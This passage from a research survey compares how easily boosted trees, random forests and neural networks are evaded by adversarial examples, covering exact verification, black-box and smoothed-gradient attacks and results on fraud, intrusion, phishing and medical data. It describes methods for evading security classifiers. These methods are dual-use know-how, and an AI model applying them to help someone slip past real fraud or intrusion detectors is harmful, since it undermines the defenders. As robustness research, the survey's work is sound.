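The choice of data is a bigger concern. Andriushchenko and Hein note that more than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1. Ordinary boosting often puts thresholds right next to these values, so a small L∞ change can cross thresholds in many pixels. Features such as incomes or transaction amounts don't necessarily cluster this way. Handwritten digits might therefore be an unusually bad case for trees, and testing on a single image task can't rule that out.

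### The gap between heuristic and exact attacks

Chen and colleagues then tested boosted trees on a wider range of data, including images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and HIGGS, a physics dataset with 28 features. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST ensembles had 200 trees and the HIGGS ensemble had 300, with trees up to eight comparisons deep in all three. The average L∞ distance was 0.072 on the full ten-digit MNIST task, 0.049 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.014 on HIGGS.

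These three figures come from a heuristic attack that uses only the model's predicted class, so they are upper bounds on the true averages. Chen and colleagues also ran the integer program on the 2s and 6s, for which the exact average was 0.064 and the heuristic attack's average was 0.168.

In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen and colleagues report both kinds of measurement for ordinary boosted trees on nine datasets. The ratios in the table are approximate for covtype, Fashion-MNIST, HIGGS and the full MNIST task, because the exact search was so slow on these datasets that it covered only 50 inputs instead of 500.

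| Dataset (number of features) | Heuristic L∞ distance | Exact L∞ distance | Ratio | Exact search time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (10) | 0.221 | 0.210 | 1.1 | 0.01 seconds |
| Diabetes (8) | 0.064 | 0.049 | 1.3 | 0.06 seconds |
| ijcnn1 (22) | 0.047 | 0.030 | 1.6 | 5 seconds |
| covtype, forest cover (54) | 0.058 | 0.028 | 2.1 | 6 minutes |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 (784) | 0.152 | 0.057 | 2.7 | 23 seconds |
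| Fashion-MNIST (784) | 0.048 | 0.014 | 3.4 | 19 minutes |
| HIGGS (28) | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 5.4 | 68 minutes |
| MNIST, ten digits (784) | 0.070 | 0.011 | 6.4 | 6 minutes |
| webspam, spam web pages (254) | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 36 | 47 seconds |

The heuristic attack was nearly exact on the two small medical datasets, but on webspam it overestimated the distance by a factor of 36. On the ten-digit task, it moved pixels by about 18 brightness steps, when 3 are enough on average. These ratios can't be applied to the neural network in the 2016 study, because the attack on that network could follow a gradient.

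The exact results also show that thin margins in boosted trees don't depend on black and white pixels. On HIGGS and webspam, which are not image datasets, the decision boundary was even closer to the inputs than on the MNIST digits.

Because exact searches are slow, Chen and colleagues developed a faster method that computes a lower bound on the smallest evading change. Its simplest version takes each tree separately, finds the worst leaf that an attacker can reach within the budget, and adds up the values of these leaves. No attack within the budget can produce a worse score than this sum, so if the sum doesn't change the class, the input is safe.

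This simple bound is too pessimistic because the boxes of the worst leaves may not overlap. The full method merges trees in small groups and keeps only the combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap. On the nine datasets, the guaranteed distance was between 66% and 100% of the exact distance. On HIGGS, the method took 1.3 seconds per input, compared with 68 minutes for the exact calculation.

The smallest evading change lies between a distance proven safe and the distance of a successful attack. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) uses these two bounds to find exact minimums for a 50-tree MNIST model. Its program, Veritas, can both produce adversarial examples and prove that none exists within a given distance. Pixel brightness changes in whole steps, so once the bounds leave only one possible whole number, that number is the minimum.

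### The budget and the data

Robust test error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, depends heavily on the budget. Andriushchenko and Hein measured it on eight datasets for ordinary boosted trees up to four comparisons deep. They used the integer program only to check whether an evading change exists within the budget, which is often easier than finding the smallest one. They also measured boosted stumps, using a fast exact method.

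| Task | L∞ budget | Test error without attack, trees | Robust test error, trees | Robust test error, stumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7% | 81.0% | 98.5% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7% | 55.2% | 54.5% |
| RNA sequences | 0.025 | 3.4% | 37.6% | 42.8% |
| Digits, 1 against 5 | 0.3 | 0.1% | 90.7% | 85.4% |
| Digits, 2 against 6 | 0.3 | 0.4% | 89.6% | 99.9% |
| Sandals against sneakers | 0.1 | 1.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
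| Traffic signs, speed limit 100 against roadworks | 8/255 | 0.9% | 6.0% | 9.9% |
| Traffic signs, speed limit 30 against 70 | 8/255 | 14.2% | 31.4% | 53.7% |

The trees' robust test error is 89.6% on the 2s and 6s and 6.0% on the first pair of traffic signs, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the attacker is allowed a perturbation almost ten times as large on the digits (0.3, compared with 8/255, or about 0.03). A high error on the digits is to be expected, since 0.3 is also nearly five times the average exact distance of 0.064 that Chen and colleagues found on them.

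Calzavara and colleagues measured ordinary boosted trees on the same two digits at much smaller budgets. Robust accuracy was 98% at a budget of 0.01 and between 91% and 95% at 0.02. At 0.03, roughly the traffic-sign budget, the range given earlier is 75% to 95%, so the digits could be about as safe as the first pair of signs. The difference in budgets could therefore explain most of the gap between 89.6% and 6.0%.

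Measured robustness also depends on the dataset and the norm. On webspam, Calzavara and colleagues could establish only that robust accuracy was between 61% and 97% at a budget of 0.0008, less than a tenth of the budget at which the digit model kept 98%. The digit model looks less robust when an attacker can change any three pixels by any amount. It then misclassifies at least 35% of the test images, including those it already got wrong without an attack. On the clothing images, the figure is at least 14%.

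### Depth and the number of trees

The evidence on whether simpler trees are harder to evade is mixed. In Andriushchenko and Hein's measurements, the stumps had a higher robust error than the deeper trees on six of the eight datasets. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, trained random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths from 3 to 9. For each forest, they used exact searches to find the budget at which an attacker could evade it on about 10% of the inputs it classified correctly. On three larger or more complex datasets, this budget tended to shrink as the trees grew deeper, which means the deeper forests tended to be easier to evade. A small dataset of radar signals showed no clear pattern. The two studies differ in the type of ensemble and in the data, so they don't establish a general rule about depth.

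Once Gerlach and colleagues' forests had enough trees, adding more had little effect on robustness. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen and colleagues found mixed results for boosted trees. As an MNIST ensemble grew from 20 to 200 trees, the average distance rose from 0.033 to 0.072, but on the forest-cover data it fell from 0.066 to 0.055. These distances come from a heuristic attack, so the rise on MNIST could mean either that the larger ensemble is more robust or that the attack works less well on it.

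Gerlach and colleagues found that the time needed for an exact search grew very steeply, perhaps exponentially, with both the depth and the number of trees. Forests with a tenth as many trees took between a tenth and less than a thousandth of the time. Exact studies therefore often use modest ensembles or a small sample of inputs.

### Recent measurements on tabular data

Gerlach and colleagues also measured ordinary forests and boosted trees on six tabular or similar datasets. They set each dataset's budget based on how easily an attacker could evade a random forest. They then tuned the models for both accuracy and robustness, which if anything should make them look better.

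On card-fraud data, a budget of 0.00015 reduced the boosted trees' accuracy from 76% to 3% and the forest's from 77% to 10%. On data for predicting malware infections, the boosted trees' accuracy fell from 56% to 45% at a budget of 0.007. On German credit data, it fell only from 69% to 66%, despite a larger budget of 0.06. On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, it stayed at 81% at a budget of 0.0033.

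The collapse on the fraud data is surprising, because the budget was supposed to let an attacker evade a forest on only about 10% of the inputs it got right. The forest in the final experiment had different settings and lost 87%, so robustness on this dataset may depend strongly on how the model is tuned. High robust accuracy also needs careful interpretation. Gerlach and colleagues point out that a model can become robust by predicting the most common class for almost every input, since an attacker can't easily change a prediction that hardly depends on the features.

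The clearest counterexample to the 2016 ranking is in network-intrusion detection. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained an XGBoost model with 300 trees of depth 8, a random forest with 100 trees and two neural networks. Each input is a "flow", a record of one network connection with 82 numerical features, such as packet sizes and timings. The attacker changes a malicious flow to try to lower its score below the alarm threshold, which Zaro set so that about 1% of harmless traffic triggers an alarm.

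Zaro let the attacker change only 42 of the 82 features, those an attacker could plausibly influence by changing which packets they send and when. The server's replies and certain protocol fields stayed fixed. The integer program also had to keep whole-number features whole and every minimum, mean and maximum in the right order. Zaro applied the budget on a logarithmic scale. A budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature, and a budget of 0.5 lets them increase it fivefold.

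At a budget of 0.2, the solver certified that the XGBoost model still detected practically 100% of the malicious flows and the forest at least 99.8%. At 0.5, detection was between 99.3% and 99.7% for XGBoost and between 98.8% and 99.3% for the forest. These are ranges because the solver left some flows undecided. Across all runs, each with up to 200 flows per type of attack, it found only 55 evasions and left 49 cases undecided.

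At the same budget of 0.5, a search attack reduced detection to 18.7% for a convolutional network and 66.7% for a transformer. These attacks were heuristic, so the networks' true robustness can only be lower. The same asymmetry favoured the neural network in the 2016 study, where it came out ahead of the trees. Here the trees come out ahead despite the asymmetry, so a weak attack can't explain their lead. Zaro treats the 0.5 budget as a stress test rather than a realistic attack. At 0.2, the networks still detected over 90% of the flows.

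Zaro had not expected the trees to be so robust. One possible explanation, which Zaro did not test, is that many of the trees' thresholds are on features the attacker was not allowed to change. Their robustness would then come from the restrictions on the attacker rather than from their lack of a gradient. Repeating the exact search with all 82 features open to change would help test this.

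## Gradient, finite-difference and search attacks on the same trees

Exact searches are slow, so most robustness tests use faster attacks. Attacks that follow a gradient, or an estimate of one, can fail on a model without a useful gradient and make the model look robust. Researchers had already seen this problem in neural networks.

### Neural networks with obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly.

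A gradient can become useless in three ways. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the model includes a step that has no derivative. Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence adds randomness. Vanishing and exploding gradients are too small or too large to use, usually after a very long chain of calculations. Tree ensembles are an extreme case of shattered gradients because their derivative is zero or undefined at every point.

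Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that an attack is failing because of the gradient, even though adversarial examples exist:

- A single-step attack works better than one that takes many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
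- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

An attacker can work around shattered gradients by running the network unchanged to get its output, but replacing the non-differentiable step with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still produces adversarial examples. Attacks that also used the smooth function to compute the output were far less effective against one defence and failed against another.

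One of the defeated defences, thermometer encoding, resembles a layer of decision stumps. It replaces each pixel value with a series of bits that record whether the value is above 0.1, above 0.2, and so on. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. As in a tree, a change that crosses no threshold has no effect. The designers wanted to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

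The designers tested the encoding on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with their own attack. At an L∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps, the network was still 50% accurate. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 0%. Combining the encoding with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) had appeared to raise robust accuracy to 80%. The attack with ramps reduced this to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The designers' own results had already given reason to doubt the 80% figure, because a black-box attack using examples transferred from another network had cut accuracy to 67%, lower than their white-box attack had.

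Binarised neural networks pose a similar problem for gradient attacks. Their weights, and often their units' outputs, can only be +1 or −1, which saves memory and computation. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) points out that this discrete structure makes gradient attacks less effective, and proposes a combinatorial search instead.

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, presented robustness to some attacks as a benefit of binarisation. With an FGSM budget of 0.3 on MNIST digits, their largest plain binary network kept an accuracy of 78%, while an ordinary network of the same size kept 17%. But when they made the FGSM examples on a surrogate network, the binary network kept only 39% and the ordinary network kept 73%. Galloway and colleagues suspected that the binary network's gradients had misled the direct attack. A binary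 network with a small learned scaling factor kept only 16% under direct FGSM, about the same as the ordinary network.

Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, attributed this "fake robustness" to vanishing gradients. A network converts its raw class scores into probabilities before computing the loss. If the correct class leads a single rival by 40, its probability differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the loss has almost no slope. Dividing all the scores by ten reduces the lead to 4 and raises the difference to about 0.018. The predictions don't change, because the classes stay in the same order.

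Gupta and Ajanthan attacked five CIFAR-10 networks with binary weights, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. Ordinary PGD reduced their accuracies to between 9% and 47%, and PGD with rescaled scores reduced all five to 0%. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradient, reduced one network's accuracy to 0.4%, compared with 27% under ordinary PGD. On the matching full-precision network, PGD was slightly stronger than Square Attack.

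Rescaling the gradient can't make a gradient attack work on trees, because a derivative of zero stays zero at any scale. The attacker has to smooth the splits or search without a gradient.

### Three attacks on boosted trees and forests

In July 2026, Rajhans and Khawarey compared three black-box attacks on XGBoost models and random forests. One of their four security datasets contained phishing web addresses, with 48 features. The other three contained network-traffic records: UNSW-NB15 (43 features), NF-ToN-IoT (10 features) and HIKARI-2021 (83 features), which covers encrypted traffic. They ran the attacks at ten L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations and averaged the resulting accuracies to get the Robustness Index.

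ZOO (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is a finite-difference attack designed for neural networks, where it matched one of the strongest white-box attacks. The version used on the trees changes each feature by a tiny amount to estimate the derivative with respect to that feature, then takes a step based on the signs of the estimates.

HopSkipJump uses only the model's predicted class. It starts from a misclassified point and runs a binary search between that point and the original input to find the decision boundary. It then samples random points near the boundary, uses their classes to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, steps in that direction and repeats.

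Square Attack uses the model's scores or probabilities. It changes a random group of features by the full budget and keeps the change if the model's loss rises. It is named after the square patches it alters in images.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy without attack | Index, ZOO | Index, HopSkipJump | Index, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
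| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |

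On the phishing data, ZOO barely reduced XGBoost's accuracy at any budget, while Square Attack reduced its average accuracy to 36%. The choice of attack also affects which ensemble looks safer. XGBoost has a higher index than the forest on all four datasets under ZOO, but only on UNSW-NB15 under Square Attack. Someone who tested only with ZOO would therefore choose the wrong ensemble on three datasets, although the difference on NF-ToN-IoT is small.

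Rajhans and Khawarey also attacked a small neural network on two of the datasets. On the phishing data, its accuracy was 0.857 without attack, and its index was 0.610 under FGSM and 0.725 under PGD. On UNSW-NB15, its accuracy was 0.774 without attack, and its index was 0.692 under FGSM and 0.733 under PGD.

### Why ZOO fails inside a leaf

In the toy fraud detector, the payment with amount 0.6 and account age 0.7 has a score of +0.1. If ZOO changes the amount by 0.001, the payment stays in the same box, so its score doesn't change and the estimated slope is zero. If the amount is 0.5005 instead, lowering it by 0.001 crosses the threshold at 0.5. The score falls by 1.0, and the estimated slope is 1,000. The estimate is therefore zero unless a threshold lies within the step. Square Attack makes much larger changes. With a budget of 0.15, it might lower the original amount from 0.6 to 0.45,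 which reduces the score to −0.9.

Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that ZOO's steps against XGBoost are effectively random. Their SHAP measurements support this. SHAP values divide a prediction into contributions from each feature, and they often changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. In a tree, they can change only if a feature crosses a threshold, so ZOO moved inputs across thresholds, but mostly in directions that didn't help the attack.

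Extra queries made no difference on the phishing data. When Rajhans and Khawarey increased the share of features that ZOO measured from 12% to 100%, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970. In another test, increasing the number of steps from 20 to 200 left the index at 0.920. Repeated measurements in a region where the model's output is flat give the same result. On UNSW-NB15, measuring more features lowered XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, still far above the 0.299 under Square Attack. Neither test varied the size of the change that ZOO makes to a feature, which determines whether the feature crosses a threshold.

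ZOO worked better on the forests, which Rajhans and Khawarey attribute to smoother boundaries. But a forest's output is also flat between thresholds, so "smoother" can only mean that its steps are smaller and closer together. Tree depth may have contributed. On the phishing and UNSW-NB15 data, the forest's trees were up to 12 comparisons deep and could hold 4,095 comparisons each, while XGBoost's were up to six deep and could hold 63.

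Retraining provides more evidence that ZOO is a poor measure of robustness on trees. Rajhans and Khawarey retrained the models after adding examples generated with Square Attack at the full budget, one for every four original training examples. On the phishing data, XGBoost's index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its accuracy without attack fell by only 0.1 percentage points. Yet its index under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928, so the model appeared less robust under ZOO even though it had become much harder to evade with a stronger attack.

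Results for the other retrained models were mixed. On UNSW-NB15, the forest's index under Square Attack rose from 0.184 to 0.340, and XGBoost's rose by 0.075. XGBoost's index under HopSkipJump also rose, by 0.081, so the training protected it against more than the attack that produced the examples. The phishing forest became slightly easier to evade, and its index under Square Attack fell from 0.769 to 0.720.

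### What the security study leaves open

Unequal query numbers don't explain ZOO's failure, since on the phishing data ZOO could make 980 queries per input at each budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack. The samples were small, with 300 test inputs for ZOO and Square Attack and 120 for HopSkipJump. With 300 inputs, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 3 percentage points, far less than the gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost. Most results come from single runs, but Rajhans and Khawarey repeated this XGBoost comparison with five random seeds, and the gap averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset.

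The attacks also ignored which feature values are possible. Many of the phishing features have only two or three values, spaced at least one standard deviation apart, so a budget of 0.3 can't turn one real value into another. Any evasion that uses these features requires a web address that couldn't exist. In network records, the byte and packet counts constrain each other. Real attackers, who must respect these limits, might do much worse than Square Attack did. In Zaro's exact measurements, which respected such rules and fixed about half of the features, boosted trees were almost impossible to evade.

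The study's results don't support a ranking of trees against networks, because the network faced only gradient attacks and the trees faced only black-box ones. Rajhans and Khawarey reasoned that white-box attacks are stronger when a gradient is available. But their PGD took ten steps of 0.01, which total 0.1, a third of the largest budget. In a separate test on UNSW-NB15, increasing the step size from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the network's index from 0.761 to 0.674. Running Square Attack on the network too would have shown whether a black-box attack beat a white-box one, which would have been a warning sign.

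### Searching along a direction

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, describe an attack that uses gradient estimates but needs only the model's predicted class, not its gradient or score. For any direction θ, the attack computes g(θ), the distance from the original input to the decision boundary in that direction. It does this by moving along θ until the class changes, then locating the crossing point with a binary search. It then changes θ slightly and measures g again to estimate how to turn θ to shorten the distance.

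The distance to the boundary, g, can vary smoothly with direction even when the score does not vary smoothly. For the payment at (0.6, 0.7), the boundary is 0.1 away if the fraudster changes only the amount. Tilting the direction by 30 degrees, so that the account age changes too, increases the distance to 0.1/cos 30° ≈ 0.115, and tilting it by 45 degrees increases it to 0.141. The derivative of the score is zero throughout, but the fraudster can follow the slope of g back to the shortest route. With more complicated trees, g can still jump where a path just misses the corner of a box.

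Cheng and colleagues tested the attack on LightGBM models:

| Dataset | Average number of queries | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| HIGGS | 4,229 | 0.346 |
| HIGGS | 11,139 | 0.218 |
| HIGGS | 29,598 | 0.170 |
| MNIST digits | 5,125 | 0.611 |
| MNIST digits | 11,858 | 0.558 |
| MNIST digits | 32,230 | 0.551 |

An attacker who sees only the predicted classes can therefore evade boosted trees with fairly small changes. But the attack can overestimate the distance to the boundary, because it can settle on a direction that is better than its neighbours but far from the best.

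### Searching through combinations of leaves

An attacker who knows the trees can search much more efficiently. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) represents an input by the leaf it reaches in each tree. The inputs that share a combination of leaves form a box. The attack starts from an input that the model already misclassifies. At each step, it considers combinations that differ from the current one in a single leaf, discards those that would restore the original class, and moves to the one whose box is closest to the original input. It stops when no such change brings it closer.

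Suppose the fraudster starts from a payment with amount 0.1 and account age 0.1, which the toy detector doesn't flag. The point in the same box nearest to the original payment, (0.6, 0.7), has an amount just below 0.5 and an account age just below 0.3, an L2 distance of about 0.41. Changing the leaf in the account-age stump lets the fraudster keep the original age of 0.7 and still evade the detector, which reduces the distance to just over 0.1. Changing the leaf in the first amount stump would make the detector flag the payment, so the search ends at the true minimum.

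Zhang and colleagues compared this leaf search with three other attacks on ordinary boosted trees. Cube is a random search similar to Square Attack, and SignOPT, like HopSkipJump, uses only the predicted classes. The table gives average L∞ distances, with the exact minimum for reference.

| Dataset | Exact | Leaf search | Cube | HopSkipJump | SignOPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.530 | 0.256 | 0.258 |
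| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.143 | 0.277 | 0.480 |
| MNIST, ten digits | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.117 | 0.195 |
| HIGGS | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Webspam | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.013 |

The leaf search took 0.24 seconds per image on the ten-digit task and 0.04 seconds per input on HIGGS, where the exact search took 52 minutes. It found distances at most about twice the minimum, while HopSkipJump overestimated the minimum more than eightfold on the ten digits and nearly thirtyfold on webspam. Zhang and colleagues attribute HopSkipJump's errors to the rugged decision boundary. An attack that follows the boundary in small steps may stop too early because it would have to move farther from the original input before it could get closer. The leaf search can jump past these places by changing a leaf.

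Because of this gap, HopSkipJump's high index for XGBoost on HIKARI-2021 in the security study (0.894) probably reflects the attack more than the model. Square Attack is also a random search, and a leaf search might have found evasions that it missed.

### Smoothing the splits

Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, gave trees a usable gradient by replacing each comparison with a gradual transition. Instead of sending an input entirely left or right at a threshold v on feature j, the smoothed tree sends a share of it one way, given by the sigmoid function

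1 / (1 + exp(−(xⱼ − v)/(τσⱼ))),

and the rest the other way. Here σⱼ is the feature's standard deviation, and the temperature τ sets the width of the transition. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the weight of its leaf, and the tree outputs the weighted sum of its leaf values. The attacker follows the gradient of this smoothed model and tries the resulting input on the original trees.

The temperature must be high enough to give a usable gradient but low enough to keep the smoothed model close to the original. The toy detector illustrates this at the payment (0.6, 0.7), with the same width w = τσⱼ for both features. With w = 0.05, the smoothed score has a slope of about 2.3 with respect to the amount and almost none with respect to the account age, so the gradient identifies the right feature. With w = 0.005, the slope for the amount falls to about 0.0000004. With w = 1, the gradient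 is usable, but the smoothed model still flags a payment with amount 0.4 and account age 0.7, which the original detector lets through. In the experiments, the best temperatures were between 0.026 and 0.105, depending on the dataset.

Castiglione and colleagues compared the smoothed attack with random changes and two black-box attacks. NES estimates a gradient from random samples around the input, and GenAttack is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters promising candidates. These are the accuracies of XGBoost at the smallest of three budgets:

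| Dataset | No attack | Random changes | NES | Smoothed trees | GenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 75.3% | 72.9% | 41.5% | 42.3% | 25.4% |
| Adult, income | 85.3% | 44.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Breast cancer | 96.0% | 84.5% | 9.1% | 7.6% | 7.4% |

The budget lets each feature move by up to 20 percentiles of its training values, for example from the median to the 30th or 70th percentile. This large budget helps explain why random changes alone nearly halved accuracy on the income data. The results are therefore weak evidence about very small changes, but they show that gradient attacks work on trees once the attacker smooths the splits.

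The smoothed attack took 0.3 to 2.9 seconds in these tests, compared with 19 to 181 seconds for GenAttack. But GenAttack found many more evasions on the credit data, so even a smoothed gradient can make trees look more robust than they are. Adding random noise to one feature at a time helped the smoothed attack escape flat areas, and in a separate test it reduced accuracy on the credit data from 42.5% to 36.3%.

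ZOO probably fails on these trees because it takes tiny steps along one feature at a time, rather than because it estimates gradients. NES succeeds even though it also estimates gradients from the model's outputs. It averages over random points, and if these are spread widely enough to cross thresholds, the average changes gradually as the input moves, much as the output of the smoothed trees does.

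### When queries are limited

Athalye and colleagues argue that needing a slower or more complicated search does not make a defence more robust if it only adds computing time. They would not count a defence that takes ten seconds to break as more robust than an otherwise equal one that takes one second. The leaf search and the smoothed attack support their view, since both take at most a few seconds. An attacker with a copy of the trees can run either one without querying the target.

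Query limits give more protection when the attacker has no copy of the model. A bank can limit how many loan applications a person makes, and it may return only an approval or a refusal. In Cheng and colleagues' test on HIGGS, an attacker limited to about 4,000 queries needed changes twice as large as one with 30,000. If large changes are expensive or suspicious, such a limit could prevent some attacks. It protects less if the model also reveals its scores, since Square Attack was highly effective against XGBoost with 150 queries. An attacker can also avoid the limit by preparing examples on a surrogate model.

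Query limits also protect neural networks. ZOO needs 536,406 queries to estimate the derivative for every pixel of an image once on Inception-v3, a large image classifier. On the MNIST digits, Cheng and colleagues' attack needed about 23,000 queries to reach an average L2 distance of 1.19 against a convolutional network, but only about 5,000 to reach 0.61 against boosted trees. In that experiment, the trees' lack of a gradient did not make them harder to evade or increase the number of queries needed.

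## Trees and neural networks under the same attack on tabular data

To tell whether trees or neural networks are easier to evade, an experimenter has to attack both in the same way on the same data. Djilani and colleagues came close to this when they attacked an XGBoost model, a random forest, five neural networks designed for tables, and two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. A tabular foundation model is a large network pretrained on artificial tables. It reads labelled rows from a new table as part of its input and classifies other rows without further training.

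### Loans, web addresses and patients

The study used three datasets. LCLD contains 1.2 million loans from the platform Lending Club, and the models predict which borrowers will fail to repay. URL contains 11,430 web addresses, half of them phishing. WIDS contains records of 91,713 intensive care patients, and the models predict who will die.

An altered row counts as an evasion only if it could exist. On LCLD, the attacker can't change the 19 of 47 features that the lender controls. On URL, a host name can't be longer than the whole address, and an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. Within these rules, the attacker can change each row by an L2 distance of up to 0.5.

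The accuracy figures cover only the class that the models are meant to detect: unpaid loans, phishing addresses and patients who die. A model that misses half of the patients who die therefore has 50% accuracy before the attack, even if it is right about nearly everyone who survives.

### An attack in two stages

Djilani and colleagues used the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), which Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy built from a gradient attack and a search attack (*Constrained Adaptive Attack*, 2024).

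The gradient stage, CAPGD, adapts PGD to data whose features must obey rules. It subtracts a penalty from the loss for each rule the altered row breaks, and the penalty grows with the size of the violation. The gradient then points towards valid rows as well as misclassified ones. After each step, CAPGD recalculates any feature that the rules define in terms of others. It begins with large steps and halves them when the loss stops rising. It runs twice for ten steps each, once from the original row and once from a random point nearby.

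CAA passes the rows on which CAPGD fails to MOEVA, a genetic algorithm. MOEVA favours altered copies of a row that get a low probability for the correct class, stay close to the original and break few rules. With 100 generations of 100 new copies, it tries about 10,000 candidates per row. MOEVA works on trees because it needs only the model's output probabilities. CAPGD doesn't work on trees, so only MOEVA was used against XGBoost and the random forest.

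Gradients help an attacker mainly by making the attack faster. In the 2024 tests on neural networks, the gradient attack CAPGD took 1 to 9 seconds per model and dataset, while the search attack MOEVA took 48 to 165 seconds. CAPGD also found evasions for 477 rows on which MOEVA and another search attack failed, and MOEVA found evasions for 953 rows on which the other two failed. Attacking a model only with search therefore misses some evasions that a gradient attack can find.

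### Boosted trees in the middle of the field

The table gives the percentage of positive cases that each model caught before and after the attack.

| Model | LCLD (loans) | URL (phishing) | WIDS (patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| STG (network) | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
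| RLN (network) | 68.1 → 0.0 | 94.4 → 10.6 | 77.5 → 60.9 |
| TabNet (network) | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |

XGBoost falls within the range of the networks on all three datasets. When the comparison includes the other two networks, TabTransformer and VIME, XGBoost ranks second of six on the loans, third on the web addresses and fifth on the patients. It is 2 to 10 percentage points below the networks' average on each dataset. The gap between the best and worst networks is much larger, at 49 to 58 points. The lack of a gradient is therefore a poor predictor of a model's rank, much worse than the choice of network.

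The dataset affects robustness about as much as the architecture does. Under attack, RLN, a network whose training favours few connections, caught none of the unpaid loans but 61% of the dying patients. TabPFNv2 and XGBoost work very differently, and only TabPFNv2 has a gradient, yet their results are within 9 points of each other on every dataset.

Before any attack, the random forest caught only 49.3% of the deaths among the patients. Its overall accuracy was still 90.8%, the highest of the non-foundation models, because fewer than 9% of the patients died and the forest rarely predicted death. Many of the deaths it did catch were probably close to its cutoff, where a small change is enough to alter the predicted class. A lower cutoff would raise both the 49.3% and the 11.0%, so the 11.0% partly reflects the choice of cutoff.

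### When every model faces only the search

Simonetto and colleagues also ran MOEVA alone on the five networks, with the same budget and number of generations. These results allow a fairer comparison with the trees, although they come from separate runs. The networks' accuracies before the attack differ by less than one point between the two studies.

| Model | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
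| XGBoost | 10.3 | 16.3 | 35.7 |
| Random forest | 27.5 | 48.3 | 11.0 |
| STG | 55.4 | 58.2 | 68.8 |
| VIME | 24.1 | 56.5 | 59.4 |
| TabTransformer | 10.7 | 18.2 | 59.2 |
| RLN | 0.8 | 23.6 | 67.7 |
| TabNet | 0.8 | 17.5 | 13.9 |

Without the gradient stage, most of the networks look more robust, and XGBoost's rank among the six models drops from second to fourth on the loan data and from third to last on the web address data. Some of the margins are small. On the web address data, XGBoost is 1.2 points behind TabNet, which is about the size of the random variation between runs. Still, XGBoost ranked higher under the full attack partly because the attack skipped the gradient stage on it.

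The trees' scores are probably also too high in absolute terms. Djilani and colleagues found that changing the number of generations mattered mainly on the URL data and for XGBoost and the random forest, which suggests that 100 generations were too few to find all the evasions. The forest's 27.5% on the loan data certainly overstates its robustness, since examples the researchers made against VIME cut it to 6.5%. Smoothing the trees' splits, as Castiglione and colleagues did, would have given CAPGD a gradient to follow, but Djilani and colleagues did not try this.

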